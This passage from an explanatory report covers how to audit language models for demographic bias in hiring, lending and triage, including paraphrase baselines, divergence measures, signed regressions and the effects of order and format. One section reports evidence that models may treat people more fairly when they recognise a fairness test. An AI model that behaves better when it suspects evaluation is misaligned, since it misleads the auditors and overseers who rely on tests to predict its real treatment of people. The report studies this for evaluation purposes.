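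The flip rate counts a change only if it alters the final answer. With open models, an evaluator can also read the probability of each possible answer and measure smaller shifts. Let P be the probabilities for the original prompt, Q those for the changed prompt and M the average of the two. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, summed over the possible answers k:

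KL(P‖M) = Σ P(k) × log₂(P(k) / M(k))

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. Suppose an edit lowers a lending model's probability of approving a loan from 90% to 60%. The average approval probability is 75%, the two KL terms are 0.105 and 0.078, and the divergence is their mean, 0.091. Approval is still the most likely answer, so at temperature zero this change would not count toward the flip rate. A drop from 55% to 45% would count as a flip, though its divergence is only 0.007.

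Counts of decisions can miss a consistent bias. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities with its decisions. When the text did not contain enough information to answer a question about people, Jev declined to choose 99.5% of the time, but the small probabilities it gave to the other answers still leaned towards stereotypes.

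To compare an edit with its baseline, Yang and colleagues calculate one difference for each prompt:

Δ = JSD(original, edited) − JSD(original, paraphrased)

A one-sided paired t-test then tests whether the average difference is above zero. Pairing helps because some cases are unstable under any change, which affects both terms. The team repeats the test with KL calculated directly from the original to the changed prompt. For the flip rate, which has one value for the whole dataset, they resample the cases at random at least 1,000 times and count how often the edit's excess over the paraphrase disappears.

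On MedQA, the smaller model's average divergence was 0.101 for gender swaps and 0.096 for paraphrases, again with no significant difference. The larger model changed less overall but responded more to gender swaps than to paraphrases. Its flip rate was 7.4% for gender swaps and 6.0% for paraphrases (p = 0.038), and its divergences were 0.041 and 0.032 (p = 0.016).

These results do not show that gender matters to one model and not to the other. The smaller model's p-value of 0.272 implies a standard error of about 1.3 points on the difference between its flip rates under gender edits and under paraphrasing. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −2 to +3 points, a range that includes the larger model's excess of 1.4 points.

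### The triage data re-examined

The method changed the conclusion most clearly in a re-analysis of MedPerturb, a set of original and edited patient descriptions. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to swap or remove each patient's gender, add hedges such as "maybe", or make the writing more colourful with exclamations and words such as "really". Four models and a panel of medical students then answered three yes-or-no questions about each patient: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should come in, and whether they should be given a test, a referral or another resource. The team concluded that gender and style influenced the models more than they influenced the students.

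The conclusion rested on mutual information, a measure of how well the answers to the original prompts predict the answers to the edited ones. The team took a higher value to mean more stable decisions, but the highest possible value is lower when the answers vary less. A model that says yes in 99 of 100 cases and never changes an answer scores only 0.056, using natural logarithms. A reader who says yes half the time and changes a fifth of the answers scores 0.19, and so looks more stable than the perfectly consistent model. Gourabathina and colleagues chose mutual information because the models said yes almost always or almost never to some questions, but it is least informative in those cases. Their comparison between models and people would therefore be weak even without the problem of rewording.

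Yang and colleagues repeated the test on 100 patient descriptions with two Llama 3.1 models, using five measures: flip rate, the two divergences, mutual information and the phi coefficient (the ordinary correlation between two sets of yes-or-no answers). The four edits, three questions, five measures and two models made 120 tests. The edit had a significantly larger effect than the matched paraphrases in only five of them after a Bonferroni correction. All five were for colourful language on the smaller model, where it flipped decisions about home care 17 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. None of the gender tests was significant.

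Rerunning the same prompt would have been a weaker baseline than paraphrasing it. The 120 tests cover 24 combinations of edit, question and model, and in 14 of them the edit changed the answers more than rerunning the prompt did. Only two of those 14 also exceeded the paraphrase baseline. On two of the three questions, for example, the larger model reacted to a gender swap, but not detectably more than to a paraphrase. The two comparisons use different statistics, so the change of baseline may not account for the whole drop from 14 to two.

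The team ran two controls to check that the method was neither too strict nor too lenient. For the positive control, they swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?" The smaller model's answer flipped in 87% of cases and the larger model's in 96%, far more often than after paraphrasing. For the negative control, they made the patient one year older and asked the same question. On the smaller model, only one of the five measures, KL, showed a significant effect, and it barely crossed the 5% threshold. The positive control shows that the method can detect a very large effect, but it gives little evidence about whether the method can detect differences of a few points.

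The team used a simulation to test smaller effects. They took the Llama models' real outputs, added random noise to represent ordinary sensitivity to wording, and gave the edited version extra noise of a known size. They then counted how often each measure detected the difference.

| Measure | Needs output probabilities | Shows who is favoured | Power in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | No | No | Close to the 5% false-alarm rate |
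| Mutual information and phi | No | No | Close to 5%, and zero for one model that almost always said yes |
| Jensen-Shannon and KL divergence | Yes | No | High for moderate effects |
| Signed regression | Yes, as the team used it | Yes | Not simulated |

The simulation supports using the divergences instead of the flip rate to detect whether an edit has any unusual effect. But the extra noise was as likely to raise a patient's chance of a "yes" as to lower it, so the simulation did not test how well these measures detect a consistent preference for one group.

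### Size and direction

Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 pairs of loan applications that differ only in gender, and the agent's decision flips in 140 of them. Matched paraphrases also flip 140 of 1,000 decisions, so the gender edit appears to flip decisions no more often than rewording does.

| Pairs in which only the man is approved | Pairs in which only the woman is approved | Flip rate | Signed gap |
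|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | 14% | 0 points |
| 95 | 45 | 14% | 5 points |

The first split indicates that the model is unstable but has no overall preference. In the second, the approval rate is 5 percentage points higher for men, and by McNemar's test a split this uneven is very unlikely to arise by chance. The comparison with paraphrases gives the same result for both splits because it uses only the total number of flips.

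Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, explain why flip rates are so insensitive to real gaps. If a model approves one version with probability p and the other with probability q, the chance that a single run of each will disagree is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

The part in square brackets is the average rate at which two runs on the same version give different decisions. The edit adds only the square of the difference between the two approval rates. With approval rates of 30% and 40%, two runs on the same version differ 45% of the time on average, and runs on different versions differ 46% of the time, so a 10-point gap adds one point to the flip rate. The Jensen-Shannon divergence also grows with the square of the shift when the shift is small.

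A signed measure avoids this problem. Yang and colleagues used one on professional biographies, asking two Qwen3 models whether each subject was a professor or a nurse. For each biography they fitted

Δ = β × d + ε

Here Δ is the log-odds of "professor" in the edited version minus the log-odds in the paraphrased version, where the log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of "professor" divided by the probability of the other answer. The variable d is +1 if the edit turned a man into a woman and −1 if it turned a woman into a man, and ε is the remaining variation. The estimate of β was about −0.5 for both models, so changing the subject to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit. That would reduce a 50% probability to 38%.

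The effect was extremely unlikely to be chance, but across 4,472 biographies the gender swap raised the flip rate by only 0.6 or 0.7 points more than paraphrasing did. The models usually assigned such a high probability to one profession that a shift of half a unit rarely changed the answer. In a separate set of 1,724 biographies, the smaller model's excess flip rate was no longer significant, while the regression result was still highly significant. The same shift would change more decisions for a lender with many borderline applicants.

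The distinction between size and direction also limits what we can conclude from the team's best-known null result. In 2023 Tamkin and colleagues reported discrimination by Claude 2.0 on DiscrimEval, their set of yes-or-no decisions about people. Yang and colleagues ran 70 of its scenarios on the two Llama models, comparing a White 60-year-old man with 14 alternatives that each differed in gender, race or age. Describing the person as Black raised the larger model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to raise a 50% chance to 73%. But none of the 14 contrasts had a significantly larger effect than a matched paraphrase on any of the five measures.

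All five measures ignore direction. Paraphrases that moved each decision by about one unit, half up and half down, would produce a similar divergence but an average effect near zero. The result therefore does not rule out a consistent preference for Black applicants. Yang and colleagues did not run the signed regression here because each contrast starts from a single reference profile and cannot run in both directions, as the biography edits do. But they did use it on pain-treatment cases, where every comparison also started from White patients.

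Those cases come from Q-Pain, a set of 50 descriptions of patients in pain whose race and gender an evaluator can vary. When Yang and colleagues repeated the original 2021 test on GPT-2 Large, an old and weak model, five of 28 comparisons between groups were significant. For four of the five, a matched paraphrase also changed the model's answers significantly. They take this as a reason to doubt that race caused the differences, but it is a weak one, because a model can respond to both race and rewording. The regression is better evidence. It showed no significant disadvantage for Black or Asian patients relative to matched paraphrases, in GPT-2 Large or in two newer models.

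### Why one wording is not enough

A signed gap can still be misleading if the evaluator uses the same wording for every pair. Suppose the 95-to-45 split came from applications that say either "male applicant" or "female applicant". The model might favour men, or it might react to some accidental feature of those two phrases. If the phrases alone produce a 5-point gap, they will do so in every batch, so running more pairs would measure the gap more precisely without showing whether gender caused it.

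Some of the error in the measured gap comes from the limited number of pairs and shrinks as the evaluator runs more of them, but the error that comes from the wording shrinks only as the evaluator adds more wordings. If the gap typically varies by 2 points between wordings, a test with a single wording has an error of about 2 points however many pairs it includes, while averaging over ten independent wordings reduces that error to about 0.6. Arcuschin and colleagues' four gender edits gave results spread over about 2 points, though some of that spread was sampling noise.

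The same thing can happen with a single name. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, asked Gemma 3 12B to rate patients' pain from 0 to 10 and used two names for White men, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. The model rated patients from the other seven groups 0.133 points higher on average than Greg Baker but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh. The differences are tiny, but a test that used only Greg Baker would have suggested that the model rated White men's pain lower than everyone else's. Comparing Greg with Todd also provides a useful baseline, because it changes the name without changing the race or gender it is supposed to signal.

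A baseline with fixed wording can cause the same problem. As a simpler alternative to paraphrasing, Yang and colleagues added one irrelevant sentence to the start of each prompt. In the Q-Pain regression, Qwen3-8B's estimated effect for Asian patients was −0.11 relative to the paraphrases and +0.32 relative to the added sentence. The estimates have opposite signs, though neither was significant. The biography test is partly protected against this problem because half its edits ran in each direction. If the baseline text raises every answer by the same amount, the resulting errors in the two halves cancel.

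Averaging over several wordings removes only the differences that vary from one wording to the next. If every description of one group is longer or more formal than the matching description of the other, the average will still include the effect of that difference. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) used several phrasings of each scenario so that wording effects could cancel in the signed gap. This works only if the evaluator writes the phrasings so that accidental features do not consistently accompany one group.

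### What a null result leaves open

A paraphrase can change the meaning of a prompt, especially when it has to change a lot of text. The patient whose arms hurt after sneezing originally asked only whether to worry. To match the colourful version, GPT-5.2 wrote a long paraphrase in which the patient also asked whether to treat the problem as urgent and described the pain as "more of an ache than a sharp stab". A doctor could reasonably answer that message differently. Paraphrases that change the facts make the baseline too large and a real effect of the edit harder to detect. Yang and colleagues therefore read a null result as a failure to distinguish the edit from rewording, which is weaker than a finding of no effect.

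Small samples make such failures more likely. The MedPerturb re-analysis had 100 cases, DiscrimEval had 70 and Q-Pain had 50. If 10% of pairs are discordant, the gap must be at least about 9 points for even a signed test on 100 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The more sensitive measures also require answer probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide. An evaluator can estimate these probabilities by running each prompt many times, but with ten runs the standard error for a single prompt can be as high as 16 percentage points. The signed gap can be calculated from the decisions alone, so it works with any model.

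An evaluator who wants to show that an effect is small needs an equivalence test. The evaluator chooses the largest acceptable difference and checks whether the whole confidence interval lies within it. Young and Matthews did this with 17 current models, some in several configurations. None of their 1,386 comparisons between patient groups was significant after correction across the study. On the Q-Pain cases, they also showed that 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were smaller than a quarter of a point. The results for treatment decisions were less certain. Of the 238 differences in how often the models offered an opioid, 229 were demonstrably smaller than 10 percentage points, but only 170 were smaller than 5.

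## How the format of the test changes its verdict in hiring, lending and triage

In Young and Matthews' study, the format of the question affected how certain the result was. The format can also change the result, since a model may seem to favour one group when it scores applications one at a time and another when it ranks them side by side. An evaluator therefore needs to know what each format can detect.

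### Scores, decisions and choices

Suppose a lending agent behaves as if it scored applications out of 100. It gives 71 to an application in a man's name and 70.6 to the same application in a woman's name. The table shows how that difference would appear in four test formats.

| Format | Man | Woman | Apparent effect of gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5, one step per 20 points | 4 | 4 | None |
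| Yes or no, with approval from 60 points | Yes | Yes | None |
| Choice between the two, with a tie if they are within 1 point | Tie | Tie | None |
| Choice between the two, no ties | Chosen | Not chosen | The man always wins |

In a forced choice, a model that leans even slightly toward one option always picks that option. Ratings and yes-or-no decisions reveal the lean only when the application is close to a boundary. The relevant format is the one the lender will use. A lender that judges each application against a fixed standard would rarely see the lean, but one that must pick between near-equal applicants would see it often.

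A model's yes-or-no decision can stay the same even when its score changes. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, gave four open-weight models 210 synthetic résumés for 14 jobs and ran each one 20 times. Removing three required qualifications lowered the average score out of 100 in at least 13 of the 14 jobs for every model. It lowered the shortlisting rate in only 2 to 12 of the jobs, depending on the model. MiniMax-M3's average score for one software engineer fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model shortlisted every version every time. If removing three required qualifications doesn't change the decision, an unchanged decision after a name swap is weak evidence that the name has no influence.

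The choice of output can also change which group seems to benefit. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 2,484 résumés, each in versions for two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The prompts asked for a salary estimate, a list of suitable jobs and a short recommendation, and assigned each model two roles, ordinary recruiter and senior HR expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, average salary estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the men's versions. The job lists leaned only slightly towards management for men, while the recommendations described women in warmer terms. By contrast, the yes-or-no hiring tests by Gao and colleagues and by Arcuschin and colleagues mostly favoured women.

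Part of that contrast may arise because Keita and colleagues changed the résumé's description of the candidate along with the name, honorific and pronouns, for example using "decisive" for a man and "empathetic" for a woman. When they held these descriptions fixed in 300 résumés, the male name, honorific and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior HR expert. The two outputs may also measure different things. A model that predicts lower pay for a woman may be describing the labour market, and could still recommend her for an interview.

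The clearest report of a reversal comes from a study of charitable aid, *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), which gave 14 models 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. The models favoured minority claimants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some minority groups when ranking requests side by side. Differences in sensitivity between the two formats cannot explain this result, because a less sensitive format should shrink a gap without reversing it. If the reversal is real, comparing people must change how the models judge them.

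### Testing for the reversal in three domains

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They paired each of 12 profiles per domain with 40 names that signalled race and gender, producing 480 applications per domain. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated each application from 1 to 5, gave it a yes-or-no decision and ranked applications in groups of four. Including follow-up experiments, the study made 40,726 requests.

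The rankings used four kinds of group:

- **Transparent:** one profile under four names, one for each race.
- **Irrelevant detail:** one profile in four versions that differed only in something like a hobby or a neighbourhood.
- **Disguised:** four profiles of different quality, with names of different races. The team rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position.
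- **Placebo:** four profiles of different quality, with names that all signalled the same race and gender.

The team's main planned test measured how much the gap between Black and White candidates in hiring changed between rating and ranking. The estimated change was 0.01 standard deviations (95% interval −0.15 to 0.17). The team also planned 36 comparisons, covering Black, Hispanic, Asian and female names in three domains and three formats. None remained significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among significant results.

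These are not 36 findings of no effect. The precision varies widely, as the results for Black and White names show.

| Domain | Rating gap in favour of Black names, in points (95% interval) | Smallest ranking gap the test could reliably detect, in positions |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.047 (0.002 to 0.092) | 0.074, after an extension |
| Lending | 0.045 (0.016 to 0.074) | 0.132 |
| Triage | 0.003 (−0.015 to 0.021) | 0.232 |

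In the earlier aid study, Black claimants gained 0.090 rating points and Asian claimants lost 0.067 ranking positions. The new ratings indicate that any advantage for Black names is smaller than 0.090 points in all three domains, though only narrowly in hiring, where the equivalence test puts the upper limit at 0.084. They do not indicate that the advantage is zero, since the lending estimate is about three standard errors above zero and would easily be significant on its own.

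The rankings support weaker conclusions. The first hiring estimate was too imprecise, so Vohra and Ravikiran added 600 disguised groups. The combined data rule out a difference of more than 0.052 positions between Black and White candidates. But the aid study had found no ranking penalty for Black claimants. Its largest ranking penalty was for Asian claimants, and the team does not report an equally tight limit for Asian candidates in hiring. In lending and triage, the rankings could neither detect nor exclude a penalty of the published size.

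The yes-or-no result in hiring looks the most precise. The shortlisting rate was 56%, and the gap between Black and White names was −0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.2. An interval that narrow, from about 600 decisions for each race, implies that the models gave almost every profile the same answer regardless of name. There were only 12 profiles, and few may have been close enough to the boundary between shortlisting and rejection for a name to matter. When the models returned their decisions through a function call, as agents often do, the interval ran from −1.2 to 4.2 points. The study concludes that function calls change nothing, but this interval does not rule out a gap of several points.

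The team also reran the original aid requests on the five models. Both effects were in the same direction as before, but both intervals included zero. Vohra and Ravikiran suggest that something in the aid materials causes the reversal, which is plausible but unproven.

### Ties and the order of candidates

Vohra and Ravikiran let the models rank candidates as equal, whereas they describe the earlier audits as forcing an order. This difference between the two studies could matter a great deal. In every transparent group, the models tied all four candidates. They did the same whenever candidates differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence of special care about race. In the disguised and placebo groups, where the profiles differed in quality, the models never tied the candidates.

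Ties of this kind can hide a slight lean, as in the third row of the lending example. Forcing a choice would expose the lean, but also any other influence that can separate identical applications, most obviously the order in which they appear.

In the disguised groups, the first-listed candidate gained an average of 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations, but the difference is too uncertain to establish that order mattered more than race or gender. Roy and colleagues found a much larger effect in the opposite direction when models compared a stronger résumé with a weaker one. Nemotron-3-Ultra picked the stronger résumé 58 percentage points more often when it came second, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45 points more often. When the stronger résumé came first, both models picked the weaker one more often than the stronger one.

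An evaluator therefore cannot correct for order by subtracting a standard amount. Presenting the options in both orders works better. Suppose a lending agent must choose between two applications that are identical except that one is in a woman's name and the other in a man's, and it makes the choice many times in each order.

| Order | Chooses the woman | Chooses the man | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
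| Woman first | 40% | 60% | 20 points for the man |
| Man first | 70% | 30% | 40 points for the woman |
| Average of both orders | 55% | 45% | 10 points for the woman |

If g is the model's preference for the woman and s is the advantage of coming second, the model chooses her with probability 0.5 + g − s when she comes first and 0.5 + g + s when she comes second. Averaging the two orders cancels s and leaves 0.5 + g. Here g is 5 percentage points and s is 15, so an evaluator who always listed the woman first would have seen the model choose her 40% of the time and reported a preference for men.

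Averaging over both orders cancels the order effect exactly only if order shifts the probability by the same amount in each. A very strong order effect can hide most of a model's preference. Suppose a model would choose the woman 60% of the time without any order effect, but order shifts the log-odds by 3 towards whoever comes second. It would choose her 97% of the time when she came second and 7% when she came first. The average is 52%, which hides most of the model's preference for her. Evaluators should therefore report the rate for each order as well as the average.

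Four candidates can be listed in 24 orders. Roy and colleagues ran all of them, but an evaluator can instead rotate the candidates so that each appears equally often in each position, as Vohra and Ravikiran did.

### When the model recognises the test

A model that detects a fairness test may show less bias than it would in actual use. Consistent with this, Lukk found that when models divided $10,000 among claimants, racial disparities averaged $36 in transparent groups and $121 in disguised ones.

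Vohra and Ravikiran measured recognition directly by showing each model a request it had received and asking what the request was for. The answers depended heavily on how they asked.

| Type of request | Called a fairness test in the model's own words | Called a fairness test in a multiple-choice question |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent group | 89% | 100% |
| Irrelevant detail | 89% | 100% |
| Disguised group | 2% | 70% |
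| Placebo group | 5% | 74% |

The placebo groups contained no racial contrast, so the high multiple-choice figure suggests that the models picked "fairness test" largely because it was one of the options. The open question is a better measure of whether models suspect a fairness test, although it may miss suspicions they don't mention.

The results do not show that recognising a test caused the models to tie candidates. The models did both in exactly the same groups, those with identical applications, which a fair judge would tie whether or not it suspected a test. Similarly, an equal split of the aid money is the natural answer when the requests differ only in the claimant's name.

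A transparent test therefore supports only the conclusion that the model treats visibly identical candidates alike when it sees them together, a situation an employer's agent will almost never face. To apply a result to deployment, an evaluator needs evidence from prompts that resemble the agent's real work. Disguised groups provide some evidence of this kind. Separate requests that each contain one application, as in Gao and colleagues' test, also provide some, because the model never sees the applications side by side. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked openly about requests with a single profile, no model described one as a fairness test.

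If models do act more carefully when they recognize a test, then unequal treatment in a test they can easily recognize is harder to dismiss than equal treatment, which might disappear in deployment.

### Adding a real employer to the prompt

Most of these tests use short prompts that say little about the job. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, also tested prompts that look more like an employer's. They gave models real IT résumés under names and pronouns that signalled race and gender, with one of four instructions not to discriminate. In simple prompts, these instructions kept the race and gender gaps in interview rates near zero.

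The team then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, Mistral Small 24B's gap in favour of Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, although the instructions against discrimination remained. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. All the gaps that emerged favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The gaps stayed about the same size when the team removed the passages about diversity from Meta's description.

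The answer format mattered too. When the three commercial models wrote one or two sentences of reasoning before deciding, the racial gap disappeared. It returned when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted too few candidates under that instruction for a gap to show, so the team used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead.

That substitution suggests a partial explanation for the main result. In simple prompts, Mistral accepted 87% of candidates, so few were close to rejection. In the realistic prompts it accepted 40%, so a slight bias could change many more decisions. But if the new details had only raised the standard, and the candidates' scores followed a logistic curve, a rough calculation suggests the 2-point gap would have grown to about 4 points. The observed gap was 11 points, so the context probably also changed how strongly the model responded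 to race.

Karvonen and Marks had evidence that race and gender mattered, although they did not use a baseline rewording. In four open models, they used a separate set of prompts to identify patterns of internal activity that distinguished the groups. They then adjusted those patterns to a neutral midpoint as the model read each résumé, which usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 point. General sensitivity to wording would not explain why adjusting these particular patterns removed most of the gap.

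These results limit what an evaluator can conclude from Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test, which used minimal prompts with no named employer. They do not contradict that test's findings, because the models in the two studies are about a year apart. Newer models may be less affected by realistic context, but a test without that context cannot show whether they are.

### Emergency patients and the question asked

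Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested triage decisions using real emergency department records in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*. They made 12 versions of each patient's record, covering two sexes and six racial groups, and left the clinical details unchanged. Seven models then rated the urgency of 2,280 versions from 1, the most urgent, to 5. In one of the largest differences, GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women an average rating of 2.38 and White men 3.05.

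The study reports significant bias in every model, but its results show no significant effect of race, sex or their combination for Gemini 2.0 Flash or o3-mini. It also assumes that neither race nor sex should affect triage, though the researchers acknowledge that sex in particular can sometimes justify a different decision. A gap between men and women is therefore not necessarily an error.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning seemed to reduce the disparities. For GPT-4o-mini, the gap between those same two groups fell from 0.66 to 0.23 levels. However, the reported averages are consistent with 65 patients for the direct answers and 129 for the reasoned ones, although 2,280 versions imply 190 patients, so the two formats may cover different patients. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned on reasoning for two models in hiring, the rating advantage for Black names also fell, from 0.075 to 0.009 points.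 The intervals for those two estimates overlap, so the evidence that reasoning reduces gaps is suggestive at best.

The largest triage experiment is by Omar and colleagues (2025). The team tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each, producing more than 1.7 million outputs, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, an announcement from their institution, Mount Sinai. Half the cases were real and half synthetic, TechTarget reports, and the versions consisted of 31 identities and an unlabelled control. The models answered four questions about each case, on its urgency, further tests, treatment and the need for a mental health assessment.

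Later studies that asked the same questions show how much the verdict depends on which question an evaluator chooses. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* reports a test of OpenEvidence, a clinical language model that tens of thousands of US physicians use daily. Its answers on urgency, tests and treatment were consistent across 100 cases and 20 labels, so an evaluator who asked only about urgency would have found no problem. But OpenEvidence recommended mental health screening in 78% to 87% of responses about homeless patients and 47% of those about Black transgender women, compared with 9% when the case had no label.

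GPT-5 produced disparities on more of the questions. *New model, old risks* describes a retest on 500 cases in which the model assigned several marginalised groups higher urgency but less advanced testing. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, it recommended a mental health assessment in every case. In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) also found the largest gaps in mental health referrals, especially when the case was ambiguous. Some difference in screening could be medically defensible if a group faces a higher risk. The tests measure how strongly a label changes the recommendation, and clinicians would have to judge how much change the risk justifies.

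### The missing baseline

Vohra and Ravikiran, Karvonen and Marks, and Lee and colleagues did not compare their edits with a baseline rewording of the same application or patient record. Keita and colleagues repeated some identical prompts, which is a weaker baseline. Vohra and Ravikiran came closest by including irrelevant details and placebo names as controls. But the models declared a tie in every group whose members differed only in an irrelevant detail, so that control could not show how far a harmless edit moves a ranking.

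They also reworded the instructions, but a flaw in how they first assigned names to profiles put the Black names on weaker profiles. Under one new wording, hiring applications with Black names averaged 3.01 and those with White names 3.43. The same profiles had already averaged 2.96 and 3.39 under the original wording. When the team gave every profile an equal share of names from each group, the averages were 3.23 for Black names and 3.17 for White names. A control can therefore introduce a false gap if the two groups do not receive the same applications.

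Omar and colleagues' unlabelled control has a different weakness. Describing a patient as homeless is a compound edit relative to that control, because it both gives the patient's housing status and adds a detail, and a model may treat any added detail as a hint that it matters. Adding a medically irrelevant detail instead, such as the patient's favourite sport, would show how much of the change in the model's decisions comes from adding any detail at all.

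## What a changed name or group label stands for

Comparing a name change with a baseline rewording can show that a model reacts more strongly to the name than to other changes of the same size, but not what the model infers from the name. If a loan application contains little other information about the applicant, an agent may infer her likely income, age or schooling from her name, and any of these inferences could determine its decision.

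### What a model fills in

Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found this kind of inference in an experiment on grocery prices, which they ran to learn whether a language model could replace human participants in market research. They took 40 products from Walmart's website, varied each price in eleven steps from zero to twice the regular price, and asked GPT-4o mini to decide as a customer whether to buy. Each prompt gave a single price and did not mention the experiment. For comparison, 991 people answered similar questions.

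People bought less as prices rose, but the simulated customers bought more at first and then less, even when Gui and Toubia left out the free products. An earlier step in the study, in which they asked the model to fill in details left blank, suggests why. When the price was higher, the model also gave a higher price for the customer's previous purchase, a higher price for a competing brand and a later expiry date. However, the model may not rely on the details it writes when asked to decide whether the customer buys.

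In an experiment with people, a randomly chosen price cannot change what a customer paid last month. When a language model simulates the customer, it also fills in the customer's past, and the stated price can change what it fills in because the model learned from text in which high prices go with expensive shops. Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguity in the prompt. "The product costs $8" could mean that an experimenter set the price at $8 or that the price happens to be $8. The probability of purchase is P(purchase | do(price = 8)) in the first case and P(purchase | price = 8) in the second. These probabilities differ, so a model that responds to the prompt in one way must get one of them wrong, however capable it is.

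Stating the missing facts in the prompt can make the decision less realistic. When the prompt for a pack of Coca-Cola fixed the competing brand's price at $8.26, the simulated customers bought Coke whenever it cost that much or less, and never when it cost more. Real shoppers often don't check the other brand's price. Gui and Toubia also compared the model's predictions with the choices of a separate panel of real people, adding more detail about each simulated customer in steps. With 14 demographic facts, the predicted purchase rates missed the real ones by 22.5 percentage points on average. Adding a score for how readily the person spends money cut the error to 9.7 points, but the error rose to 19.3 points when the description contained 30 facts. They suggest that the model gave too much weight to facts that shoppers ignore. However, they added the facts in one fixed order, so the rise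 may depend on which facts came last as well as on how many there were.

To fix this, they recommend telling the model how the experimenter chose the price. In their revised instruction, they said that the price was drawn at random from a stated range and that the customer would see only one price. GPT-4o mini's average error fell from 53.2 to 39.7 points. Every other GPT model they tried also improved, by between 1% and more than 60%. Training the model on survey answers reduced the error far more, to 13.4 points, and including the explanation in both training and testing lowered it further, to 11.3.

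This evidence is harder to interpret than it looks because the revised instruction changes two things at once. It changes the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts customers, and it gives a price range whose midpoint is the regular price. Either change could have reduced the error. The average error of 39.7 points is also still very large, given that a program that always answered "50%" could never be off by more than 50 points.

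### A name carries several signals

Gui and Toubia wanted the model to imitate people in an experiment, so whatever it inferred from the price was an error. An evaluator testing a lending agent wants to know what the agent does, and an agent that guesses income from a name in a test may well do the same with real applicants. The gap between two names therefore correctly measures the agent's response to those names, but not all of it can be attributed to race.

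A small causal graph shows the difficulty. Each line is a path by which a changed name could change the decision:

- name → guessed race → decision
- name → guessed class → decision
- name → guessed age → decision
- name → guessed migration history → decision
- name → decision

The last path covers any reaction to the name itself, such as its length or rarity. Outside the test, arrows also run into the name, because parents' race, class, country of origin and generation influence what they name a child. Assigning names at random removes those incoming arrows. The agent has no information about the random assignment, so the arrows leading out of the name stay in place. Random assignment lets the evaluator measure the name's total effect, but it doesn't separate the five paths.

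Studies of people support some of these paths. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) cites several in which distinctively Black names led people to form beliefs about social class and criminal records. The paths through age and migration history are easy to imagine. Mildred sounds older than Madison, and a Yoruba first name may suggest a family that moved from Nigeria, while Jamal may suggest a Black American family that has been in the United States for centuries. The evaluator has to test whether a particular agent draws these inferences.

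Gui and Toubia's fill-in-the-blank method is an easy way to start. The evaluator can give the model each name with an otherwise identical file and ask for the applicant's likely income, year of birth and country of birth. Names make better pairs if the model's guesses differ on race but match on the other traits. Most checks on names have been narrower. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names from birth records and then surveyed people about the race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because respondents did not reliably identify them as Black, even though the names were common among Black Americans, as Weinberger (2023) recounts in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*. Such a survey can confirm that a name signals race, but it doesn't test what else the name signals.

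### What happens when the file states more facts

Suppose a loan application omits the applicant's income, and a lending agent estimates it at $58,000 if the name is Emily and $50,000 if it is Lakisha. The agent's approval rate rises by 1 percentage point for each extra $1,000 of income, and it is also 2 points lower for Lakisha for reasons unrelated to income. In this invented example, changing the name from Emily to Lakisha lowers the approval rate by 10 points, but it would lower it by only 2 points if the application stated the income.

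| What the file says, and how the agent uses it | Gap through guessed income | Gap from everything else | Total gap in favour of Emily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income missing | 8 points | 2 points | 10 points |
| Income of $54,000, which means the same under both names | 0 | 2 points | 2 points |
| Income of $54,000, which counts for more under Lakisha's name | 0 | −1 point | −1 point |
| Income of $54,000, and the agent now approves everyone above $50,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

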